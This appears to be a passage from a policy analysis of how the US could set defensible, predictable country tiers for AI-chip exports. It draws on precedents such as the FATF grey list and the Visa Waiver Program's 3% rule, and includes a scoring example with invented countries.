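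In practice, the mixture of criteria made sense for India but did not help other countries. India had negotiated reforms with Washington and could see that they led to its promotion. Mexico, which also belonged to three regimes, could not tell from the rule how to leave A:6, because BIS did not say how much weight it had given to regime membership and how much to the defence partnership. India's promotion was also less valuable than it seemed, because it did not get India into the first tier for AI chips in January 2025.

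### Equivalent controls, item by item

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) imposed a worldwide licence requirement on certain quantum computers, chip-making tools, 3D-printing equipment and related technology. It waived the requirement for countries that had themselves "implemented equivalent technical controls" on the same items. No multilateral regime had yet agreed to control these items.

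The waiver applies to each item separately. The first table, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), listed Italy and the United Kingdom as eligible for every item and six other countries as eligible for some. Spain, for example, could receive certain etching tools without a licence but not the listed 3D-printing equipment.

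Countries then joined quickly. Eleven days after the rule took effect, BIS added Denmark and Finland and changed Japan's entries "to match the implementation by these countries", according to its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). Norway followed in November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia on 2 December. Under this method, a country's eligibility can vary by item. In the 2 December table, Slovenia qualified for technology to make an advanced type of transistor, but New Zealand did not.

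South Korea was not among the exempt countries, although it makes some of the world's most advanced chips. Its Foreign Trade Act did not let it control items beyond those agreed in the international regimes, according to Daum's *US’ new export controls to have little impact on Korean businesses* (2024). The consequences were mild, because BIS would presume approval for licence applications from South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *US Quantum Computing and Next-Generation Semiconductor Export Controls* still reported worries that South Korean companies would be at a disadvantage against those in exempt countries.

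In March 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted South Korea from parts of the US controls on Russia because the country had committed to similar controls. The 2024 exception required a country to have already implemented similar controls. South Korea moved toward meeting that requirement in December 2024, when it proposed controls on 21 more items, including quantum computers, and planned to apply them in the first half of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*.

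By the summer of 2026 South Korea also had its own controls on AI chips and was proposing to tighten them. BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026) explains that the existing control covered chips with both a TPP of at least 6,000 and a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The proposal would drop the data-transfer condition. The US exception gave South Korean officials a specific requirement to write into law, but it doesn't fully explain these controls, since Washington was also pressing its allies directly.

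This exception also sheds some light on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published six weeks after the December table. Of the 14 foreign countries in that table, 13 were among the rule's 18 first-tier destinations. The exception was Slovenia. The five first-tier destinations missing from the table were Belgium, Ireland, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan. The Jaccard index for the two lists is

J = 13 / (14 + 18 − 13) = 13/19 = 0.68

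That is higher than the figure for membership of all four regimes (0.57) and about the same as that for the Cold War COCOM list (0.67). The table also separates Denmark from Luxembourg, which none of the membership lists could do. This is some of the best public evidence that BIS meant what it said about rewarding governments for their controls.

The overlap between the two lists doesn't prove that equivalent controls were the test, though. Countries with large technology industries have more reason to control quantum computers and chip-making tools, so the lists could overlap because both tend to include rich technology producers. And if equivalent controls were the test, BIS made six mistakes by leaving out Slovenia and including five countries that had not yet qualified. The table includes neither Ireland nor Austria, so it doesn't explain why they were treated differently.

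One weakness of this method is that the Bureau of Industry and Security compares the technical content of each country's controls, which is weak evidence of whether customs officers enforce them. The regulation can also be out of date. In April 2025, *§ 740.24 Implemented Export Control (IEC)* still referred to the September version of the table, which did not include Norway, the Netherlands, New Zealand or Slovenia. The method is attractive for chip tiers because a country can enter by passing a law whose terms its officials can read in advance, though someone would still have to check enforcement at the port.

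### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989, tries to check what happens in practice. It keeps a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list, for countries that have serious gaps in their defences against money laundering and terrorist financing but have promised to close them.

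Its evaluators assess each country on 40 recommendations about laws and institutions and on 11 outcomes, such as whether authorities actually convict money launderers. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, any of these results could lead to a referral for closer review:

- ratings of "non-compliant" or "partially compliant" on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations
- the same poor ratings on at least three of six core recommendations
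- low effectiveness on at least six of the 11 outcomes
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them low.

A referred country normally had a year to improve before FATF decided whether to list it. A listed country gets an action plan with deadlines, and FATF publishes the country's progress. When the country completes the plan, inspectors visit to see whether the reforms are real and likely to last. The member governments then decide by consensus whether to remove it from the list.

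Pakistan's case shows how this process works when it is politically disputed. FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018 and gave it a 27-point plan. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 points, but FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan with seven more, based on weaknesses that a separate regional evaluation had found. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that Pakistan was on the list because of India's efforts, which seemed to confirm Pakistani complaints that the process was political. Pakistan finished both plans, passed an inspection and left the list in October 2022.

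Both accounts of the case can be true, since rivals may have lobbied for strict treatment of Pakistan even if the weaknesses were real. The published plan made a difference because Pakistan could point to each completed item, and opponents had to name something that was still missing. Neither side had such a list in Japan's dispute with South Korea. But the second plan shows that requirements can change even when they are published.

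Researchers disagree about how much being listed reduces a country's financial flows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, found no general stigma effect on bank flows.

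These studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and measure different things. In all of them, countries tend to get listed when their institutions are already in trouble, so investors may leave because of that trouble rather than the listing. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that the cost of being listed is somewhere between negligible and very large.

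There is better evidence that listing changes laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing as the standards required. Morse attributes this to banks and investors, who treat the list as a sign of risk and so give governments a financial reason to get off it. A chip tier could similarly affect people who finance data centres, and the government that assigned the tier could not easily control how strongly they reacted.

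Whether the list is biased is harder to settle. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014), in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, criticised earlier evaluations for unclear objectives and for making little use of data on results. FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa, so membership doesn't guarantee protection. But critics often complained that the list included many poor countries that handled little of the world's dirty money. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on countries with larger financial systems and to give the least developed countries more time.

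FATF kept its test of conduct and added a test of how much damage a failure could do. That change is relevant to chip tiers because a country with weak controls can still pose little danger if hardly any AI chips pass through it, as is the case with Yemen.

### Poland and the 3% rule

The Visa Waiver Program comes closest to a purely numerical test. It lets citizens of participating countries visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa. By law, a country generally qualifies only if US consular officers refused fewer than 3% of its citizens' applications for visitor visas in the previous fiscal year. The country must also issue secure passports, share information about travellers and let Americans visit without a visa. The Department of Homeland Security decides which countries qualify, in consultation with the State Department.

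Poland dropped its visa requirement for Americans in 1991, but could not get the United States to do the same for Poles. The United States refused about 25% of Polish visa applications in 2007. Congress then allowed a temporary waiver for countries with refusal rates of up to 10%, and seven countries, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and South Korea, used it to join the Visa Waiver Program in November 2008. Poland's rate was still 13.8% that year. By 2012 it had fallen to 9.3%, low enough to qualify, but the waiver had lapsed in July 2009 because the United States had not introduced a biometric system for recording departures.

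Polish governments complained that an ally with troops in Iraq and Afghanistan deserved better treatment. US officials always answered by citing the 3% limit on visa refusals. Poland's refusal rate was 3.99% in fiscal year 2018. It fell to about 2.8% in fiscal year 2019, and Poland joined the Visa Waiver Program on 11 November 2019, six weeks after that fiscal year ended.

Poland's wait for visa-free travel was much longer, but it always knew why it had failed to qualify and by how much. When it faced AI chip restrictions in January 2025, its ministers could not find out what they had to change, though the effect on its companies was less immediate.

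The refusal rate is clear, but it measures how consular officers judged visa applicants, whereas the programme's main immigration concern is visitors who overstay. Some people refused a visa would have gone home on time, and some who would overstay do not apply until travel becomes easier. US officials also produce the figure themselves, so a change in how strictly they interview applicants can move a country towards or away from the threshold.

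The threshold hasn't removed discretion either. The United States removed Argentina from the programme in 2002 and Uruguay in 2003, when economic crises made more of their citizens likely to stay and work illegally. Romania met the 3% refusal-rate requirement and was designated in January 2025, but the Department of Homeland Security cancelled the designation that May, before any Romanian had travelled under the programme.

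### Where the comparison with chips fails

Mistakes in chip tiers are harder to undo than mistakes in other country lists. If Japan trusts the wrong country, it can require licences for the next shipment, and FATF can put a country back on its list when standards slip. A government that lowers a country's chip tier stops future sales, but it can't recover chips that have already reached a Chinese data centre or models trained on them. This is a good reason to admit countries to a favoured tier more cautiously than the Visa Waiver Program needs to.

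The argument has limits, because chips lose much of their relative value within a few years as faster ones appear. It also supports inspections and caps on quantity at least as well as it supports banning exports to a country.

Smugglers can also change countries more easily than most travellers can. A chip trader can register a company in whichever country has the easiest access, sometimes within days, while a Romanian tourist can't become Polish just to use Poland's place in the Visa Waiver Program. A country's record before it enters a favoured tier may therefore be a poor guide to what happens afterwards, because the better access will attract dishonest buyers.

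The most serious difference is probably in the data. Consular officers decide every visa application, so the refusal rate is exact. Nobody knows how many chips are diverted, because investigators can count only the cases they detect. Officials would therefore have to guess whether a country met a threshold such as "less than 3% of chips diverted", even though it would look as objective as the visa rule.

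The equivalent-controls exception suits countries that could export the same technology themselves, but most countries that buy AI chips have no chip industry. The relevant laws for them are those on re-exporting American chips, which a country such as Malaysia can pass without making processors itself.

| List | Main test | Route to a better position | Disputed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's preferred destinations | Treaties, all regimes and catch-all controls | Bilateral review, with no fixed timetable | South Korea, off the list from August 2019 to July 2023 |
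| US Strategic Trade Authorization | Mostly regime membership, with partnership also counting | BIS amends its table; no published threshold | India, promoted in August 2018 with three of four regimes |
| US equivalent-controls exception | Same technical controls, judged item by item | Enact the missing controls | South Korea, missing from the tables of September and December 2024 |
| FATF grey list | 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes | Complete an action plan and pass an inspection | Pakistan, listed from June 2018 to October 2022 |
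| US Visa Waiver Program | Visa refusal rate below 3%, plus security conditions | Meet the threshold and the conditions | Poland, admitted in November 2019 |

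## How could criteria be made defensible and predictable?

Criteria are defensible when officials tie each one to a stated risk, base it on evidence and apply it the same way to similar cases. They are predictable when a government can work out its own tier, what would change it and when the next review is due.

A rule can be predictable without being defensible, or the reverse. Admitting countries in alphabetical order would be predictable but impossible to defend. A careful secret assessment of every country's customs service might be defensible, but governments still couldn't predict the result.

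### What Congress requires

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, is the law behind the chip controls. In it, Congress told the executive branch to use export controls only after considering the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary for national security or foreign policy. In a sentence that BIS cited in the AI Diffusion Rule, Congress also called for both a "transparent, predictable, and timely" system and the flexibility to deal with new threats. Officials can therefore quote that sentence to support either publishing a threshold or leaving one out.

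One purpose Congress listed is to help US forces operate with those of NATO members and other close allies. BIS could therefore probably count an alliance in a country's favour, as long as it did so openly.

Congress asked for more precision about goods and companies than about countries. The U.S. Code gives several departments the job of approving criteria for adding items to the control list and people or companies to the restricted lists, but mentions no criteria for ranking countries. A company is also entitled to learn why BIS refused its licence application, while a government has no similar right when its country drops a tier.

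States that support terrorism are an exception, because the law sets out both the test for listing a government and the conditions for removing it. The U.S. Code requires a licence to export militarily significant goods to a country if the Secretary of State finds that its government has repeatedly supported international terrorism. The finding must appear in the Federal Register. The President can lift it once the government has gone six months without giving such support and has promised not to resume, or sooner if its leadership and policies have fundamentally changed.

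The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to take public comment on export controls, because Congress exempted them from the ordinary procedure in which an agency proposes a rule and takes comments before adopting it. BIS invited comments on the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule, but only once they were in force. It received 67 comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, which ranked every country in the world, and two days before the comment period ended it announced that it would not enforce the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

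The U.S. Code requires the President to notify the Senate's banking committee and the House's foreign affairs committee before changing the export rules, and to explain the "intent and rationale" of the change. The committees should therefore have received some explanation for the five-country list, though Congress did not require the President to publish it. The committees can ask for more detail, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip diversion.

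### What a court could review

A company or government that thinks BIS chose badly will probably get little help from the courts. The 2018 act excludes the usual review of agency decisions, in which a judge can ask whether officials acted arbitrarily or ignored evidence. The National Academies noted the same exemption in the previous law, the *Export Administration Act of 1979*.

A challenger can still claim that an agency acted entirely outside its legal powers. Judge Katsas (2022) considered such a claim for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*. The Commerce Department had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on the Entity List over forced labour, and the company argued that Congress had authorised the list only for threats such as weapons and terrorism.

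The company did not get its injunction. To win, it had to show that the department had broken a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute, not just that it had misread the law in an ordinary way. Judges also give the executive branch extra deference on foreign affairs and security. The court repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

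Katsas also doubted that a court could hear such a claim when an agency had broken only its own regulations. If BIS set a pass mark for the first tier in its regulations and then turned away a country that met it, a judge might therefore decline to consider the case. The challenger would have a much better argument if Congress had written the pass mark into the statute in mandatory language. Published criteria would still be useful without court review, because other governments, journalists and members of Congress could check whether BIS was following them.

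### Two laws with criteria for countries

Congress has set criteria for countries before, and even during the Cold War it did not want a country's status alone to decide policy. In the 1979 act, Congress told officials not to decide policy towards a country "exclusively on the basis of" whether it was Communist. They also had to consider its relations with the United States and with friendly and hostile countries, and its "ability and willingness to control retransfers" of American goods.

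The act also required the President to review policy towards each country at least every three years where the United States controlled goods jointly with other states, and every year where it controlled them alone, as it does with AI chips. Congress repealed most of the act in 2018.

A law from 2010 comes closer to what chip tiers need. Congress was worried about American goods reaching Iran through third countries, and in the U.S. Code's *Title 22* it told the President to designate any country whose government allowed "substantial diversion". The President had to consider at least four things:

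- the volume of goods passing through the country to Iran
- whether its export controls were inadequate
- whether its government was unwilling or clearly unable to control the diversion
- whether it was unwilling or unable to help the United States stop shipments.

Designation would lead to a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. The President could delay this for 12 months at a time if the country's government was strengthening its controls and stopping shipments. The U.S. Code provides for American help with training and information during the delay. The designation would end when the President certified that the country had adequately fixed its controls.

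If these criteria had referred to China instead of Iran, BIS would have had to be more specific in November 2026. Singapore's officers had inspected Megaspeed together with BIS agents, which would count in Singapore's favour under the fourth criterion. For Brazil, BIS would have needed an estimate under the first criterion, and there is no public case to base one on.

The Iran law is less encouraging as a precedent for enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* reported, in about early 2022, that no country had ever been designated. Perhaps the threat alone made governments act, but it seems at least as likely that presidents avoided naming friendly countries because the penalty was so severe. Congress wrote that the President "shall" designate a country that met the test, but left the President to decide whether a country met it.

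### The security exception in world trade law

Country tiers appear to conflict with two basic rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Members generally may not restrict exports through licences or quotas, and any advantage a member gives to trade with one country should extend to all other members.

A state can escape both rules through the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The exception covers action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in certain situations. The two relevant here are trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each state alone can judge whether the exception applies.

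In a 2019 ruling on Russia's restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine, a WTO panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It gave Russia wide freedom to define its own security interests, but required a minimally plausible connection between those interests and the restrictions, and found that Russia had met this requirement.

Saudi Arabia partly lost a similar case in 2020. It had cut ties with Qatar, and the panel accepted that this could justify denying Qataris access to Saudi lawyers in civil cases. But the panel saw no such connection between the dispute and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster copying a Qatari company's sports channels.

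In December 2022, WTO panels also rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, because they found no emergency of the kind the security exception requires. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings had no legal force. China filed a WTO complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022 as well.

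If a WTO panel judged chip tiers, the United States could argue that chips sold to Portugal might indirectly supply the Chinese military, and this is plausible enough that it might succeed. The panel would probably not ask whether Portugal was riskier than Spain. WTO law therefore requires a stated security interest and a believable link between the restriction and that interest. This is somewhat more than an American court would require, but much less than a consistent ranking of countries.

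### Proposals for better tiers

Most published proposals would have moved particular countries or raised particular limits. Few addressed the test itself.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed extending the first tier to the whole EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland. This would have removed several anomalies, including the different treatment of Ireland and Austria and the division of the EU's single market between tiers. They argued that these countries posed low smuggling and governance risks, that they were important markets for US cloud companies, and that excluding them did serious diplomatic damage. Only the first reason bears on whether the chips would be safe, and they gave no country-by-country evidence for it.

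They also proposed setting a higher national limit for India, because of its size and strategic importance, and ending the rule that approved companies could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one second-tier country. They thought the 7% limit did little for security, since these companies already had to meet strict security standards and stay within the 25% ceiling for the whole tier.

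The think tank CSIS suggested "clear graduation requirements" and an intermediate "Tier 2A", with higher allocations and faster approval of operators. Countries would qualify if they had large AI investments at risk and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. The second condition is a conduct criterion. The first would treat two countries with equally good customs services differently because one had a data centre under construction. That distinction might be sensible if the aim is to keep customers, but it isn't based on security.

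CSIS also wanted BIS to revise the quantity limits every year. A published formula could do this without annual negotiations. CSIS cites an estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, or grows about 44% a year (2^(1/1.9) = 1.44). If the limits grew at that rate, the national allocation of 790 million TPP would rise to about 1.14 billion after one year and cover roughly the same number of new chips as before. A government that wanted second-tier countries to fall behind would reject this formula, but it would then have to admit that aim.

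The security baselines that Chavez and Eitel called for in their CEPA article would do more for predictability than simply promoting countries to the first tier. But Chavez and Eitel also hoped that promotion would encourage Poland and the Baltic states to spend more on defence. If higher military spending counted towards a place in the first tier, a country could improve its position without doing more to stop chip smuggling.

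Brookings recommended shelving the AI Diffusion Rule and starting again. One of its complaints was that the criteria for approving data-centre operators were unclear, even though BIS had published many security requirements for them. An operator could look up those requirements but could not tell which combinations of company and country would be favoured by officials.

### Approving operators and finding chips

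Another option is to assess data-centre operators or individual sites and give less weight to countries. BIS already writes detailed conditions for some transactions. The Federal Register published its January 2026 conditions for H200-class chips, from which a Chinese buyer could learn more about what BIS required than Poland's government could a year earlier.

Brookings expected companies that won operator approval to build close relationships with their regulators and push for rules that protected their privileged access. New companies would then find it hard to get in, however good their security. CSIS points out that delay is also expensive, because operators borrow heavily to build data centres and have to keep paying their lenders while they wait for permission to fill them with chips. To be predictable, operator approval would need a fixed checklist, outside auditors and a deadline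 for decisions.

Officials could also check where chips are by timing their replies to a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a request to a chip and receives a correctly signed reply within 6 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 900 km. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds by fibre.

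The method can show that a chip is not in China without showing exactly where it is, since Singapore and part of Indonesia are also within 600 km of Kuala Lumpur. Network delays can only make a chip seem further away. However, a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could fake a reply from nearby, and the method cannot identify who is using the chip remotely.

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. These requirements would give officials better evidence about countries, but officials would still have to decide which countries should need a licence.

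Location checks would also help officials estimate what share of chips leaks from each country. BIS could choose 300 chips at random from a country's import records and ask the owners to prove where the chips are. If all 300 are found, officials can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the recorded chips are missing, because if 1% were missing, the chance of finding all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

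In practice they would need a larger sample, since chips sit together in racks and often disappear together. They would also miss chips that entered under false labels. Still, a sample would be much better evidence than the number of arrests.

### Scoring three invented countries

A scoring system shows how much depends on choices that officials rarely publish. Suppose BIS scores countries from 0 to 100 on four criteria, each tied to a particular risk:

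| Criterion | Evidence BIS could use | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted controls | Laws requiring a permit to re-export AI chips, and the penalties | Legal resale to China |
| Enforcement record | Share of a random sample of chips that inspectors can find | Smuggling |
| Cooperation with inspections | Share of US requests granted within 30 days | Diversion that nobody discovers |
| Data-centre security | Share of large sites that pass an outside audit, including customer checks | Theft and remote access |

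The three countries are Arden, Brill and Corran. Arden has excellent laws but too few customs officers. Brill is a trading hub with old laws, tough prosecutors and poorly protected data centres. Corran is fairly good at everything. A country needs 70 points to enter the first tier.

| | Arden | Brill | Corran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted controls | 95 | 55 | 70 |
| Enforcement record | 50 | 90 | 65 |
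| Cooperation with inspections | 65 | 85 | 60 |
| Data-centre security | 80 | 50 | 75 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **72.5** | **70** | **67.5** |
| **Total, enforcement 40%, others 20%** | **68** | **74** | **67** |
| **Total, data-centre security 40%, others 20%** | **74** | **66** | **69** |

With equal weights, Arden and Brill qualify and Corran doesn't. Changing the weights can change this result even if the countries stay the same. If BIS is most concerned about smuggling and gives enforcement twice the weight of each other criterion, Arden drops out. If it is most concerned about theft and remote access and doubles the weight on data-centre security instead, Arden qualifies and Brill drops out.

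The pass mark matters just as much. With equal weights, only Arden qualifies at a pass mark of 72, and all three countries qualify at 65.

Averages also let a strength make up for a dangerous weakness. Arden's laws do little good if nobody enforces them. BIS could prevent this by requiring at least 55 points on every criterion as well as an average of 65. Only Corran then qualifies, because Arden fails on enforcement and Brill on data-centre security. At the original cut-off, Corran failed under all three sets of weights.

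There is no neutral way to choose between these versions. BIS would have to decide which risk it cares about and set the weights to match, ideally before it has seen any scores. Otherwise officials could choose weights that admit the countries they already favour. A minimum score makes most sense for a criterion such as enforcement, where failure alone would allow chips to be diverted.

The scoring would help even governments that disagreed with the weights. With equal weights and a pass mark of 70, Corran is 2.5 points short. Raising its cooperation score from 60 to 70 would be enough, so its government would know that granting more inspections within 30 days could get it into the first tier at the next review.

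### Countries just below the line

Measurement errors would still push some countries across the line by chance. Setting a lower threshold for removal than for entry could reduce this, for example by admitting countries at 70 points but removing them only below 65.

Suppose a member's true score is 71 and officials' errors again have a standard deviation of five points. With a single cut-off at 70, the member has a 42% chance of losing its place at each review. With an exit mark of 65, it would lose its place only if officials underestimated its score by more than six points, and the chance falls to about 12%. If BIS also required two bad reviews in a row, the chance would fall to about 1%, assuming the errors were independent.

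This is inconsistent, since a member with 67 points would stay in the first tier while an applicant with 67 stayed out. The reason for the difference is that companies in the member country may have built data centres on the assumption that they could fill them. But it is better to keep the difference small than to rely on that reason alone.

Approving individual operators can make a country's tier matter less. Suppose six companies own 80% of the AI computing power in Corran, a hypothetical country. If all six pass a security audit, the US Bureau of Industry and Security could let them buy chips on first-tier terms, and Corran's tier would affect only the owners of the remaining 20%. Of those, universities and small companies could place small orders without a licence, up to a set limit.

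A country that falls below the exit mark could have a 12-month grace period, like the one in the Iran law. BIS would need to cap purchases during that time, perhaps at the previous year's level. Otherwise both honest buyers and smugglers would stockpile chips before the deadline.

### Objections to publishing the criteria

**The evidence may be secret.** If BIS learned about a smuggling route from an informant, publishing the details could endanger the informant. But BIS could publish a low enforcement score without revealing its source. Congress already allows reports under the Iran law to be classified, and it lets the Secretary of State leave confidential information out of a published finding on terrorism.

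A government still can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen, and officials could use secrecy to hide a weak case. Time limits would help. Secret evidence could justify a lower tier for only a year, after which BIS would have to confirm the problem through an inspection or a random sample. The congressional committees could examine the secret evidence during that year. Some governments would still suspect a political motive, but they would know which criterion they had failed.

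**Buyers can game published thresholds.** Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out that a buyer could get around the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders by setting up several shell companies and ordering up to the limit through each. Thirty companies ordering 1,699 H100s each could exceed a country's entire allocation. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed lowering the limit to about 300, which would raise the number of companies needed to 167, and then doubling that limit every year for three years as chips improved.

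Gaming is less of a problem when a government can raise its score only by doing what the control is meant to encourage. If a government passes a re-export law, hires customs officers and admits inspectors just to reach 70 points, BIS has got what it wanted. Gaming is a bigger problem with measures that a government can improve without reducing the risk, such as the number of arrests. Random samples are harder to manipulate because nobody knows in advance which chips the inspectors will ask to see, and BIS can keep the inspection plan secret while publishing the criteria.

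**Fixed rules react slowly.** If smugglers moved to a new country in March, a yearly review could leave BIS unable to respond until the following January. The rules could therefore give BIS an emergency power to impose a licence requirement on a country immediately. The requirement would lapse after 180 days unless BIS published a score that justified it. BIS doesn't need to change a country's tier to deal with a single suspicious buyer, because the law already lets it tell individual exporters that they need a licence.

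Discretion doesn't guarantee speed either. BIS had no published criteria constraining it, but about two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed inquiry and the licence requirement for Singapore.

**Governments want discretion for bargaining.** This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because it concerns what officials want as well as how the rules work. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought Washington could use chips to get lower trade barriers from India, persuade it to buy American oil and gas instead of Russian, and press the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. A country that can enter the first tier by meeting a published security test has less reason to make such concessions.

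One compromise would separate basic access from extra benefits. Any country that met the criteria would get the first tier's ordinary terms, while Washington could still bargain over larger projects, financing or the newest chips. It could also make exceptions in either direction if it gave its reasons. Under the Iran law, the President may similarly waive a licence requirement in the national interest but must explain the waiver to Congress.

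The United States would lose some leverage this way, but its offer would be more credible to governments that need to spend money before they see any benefit. For example, Corran's finance minister is more likely to pay for 200 new customs officers if the pass mark will still be 70 when they finish their training.
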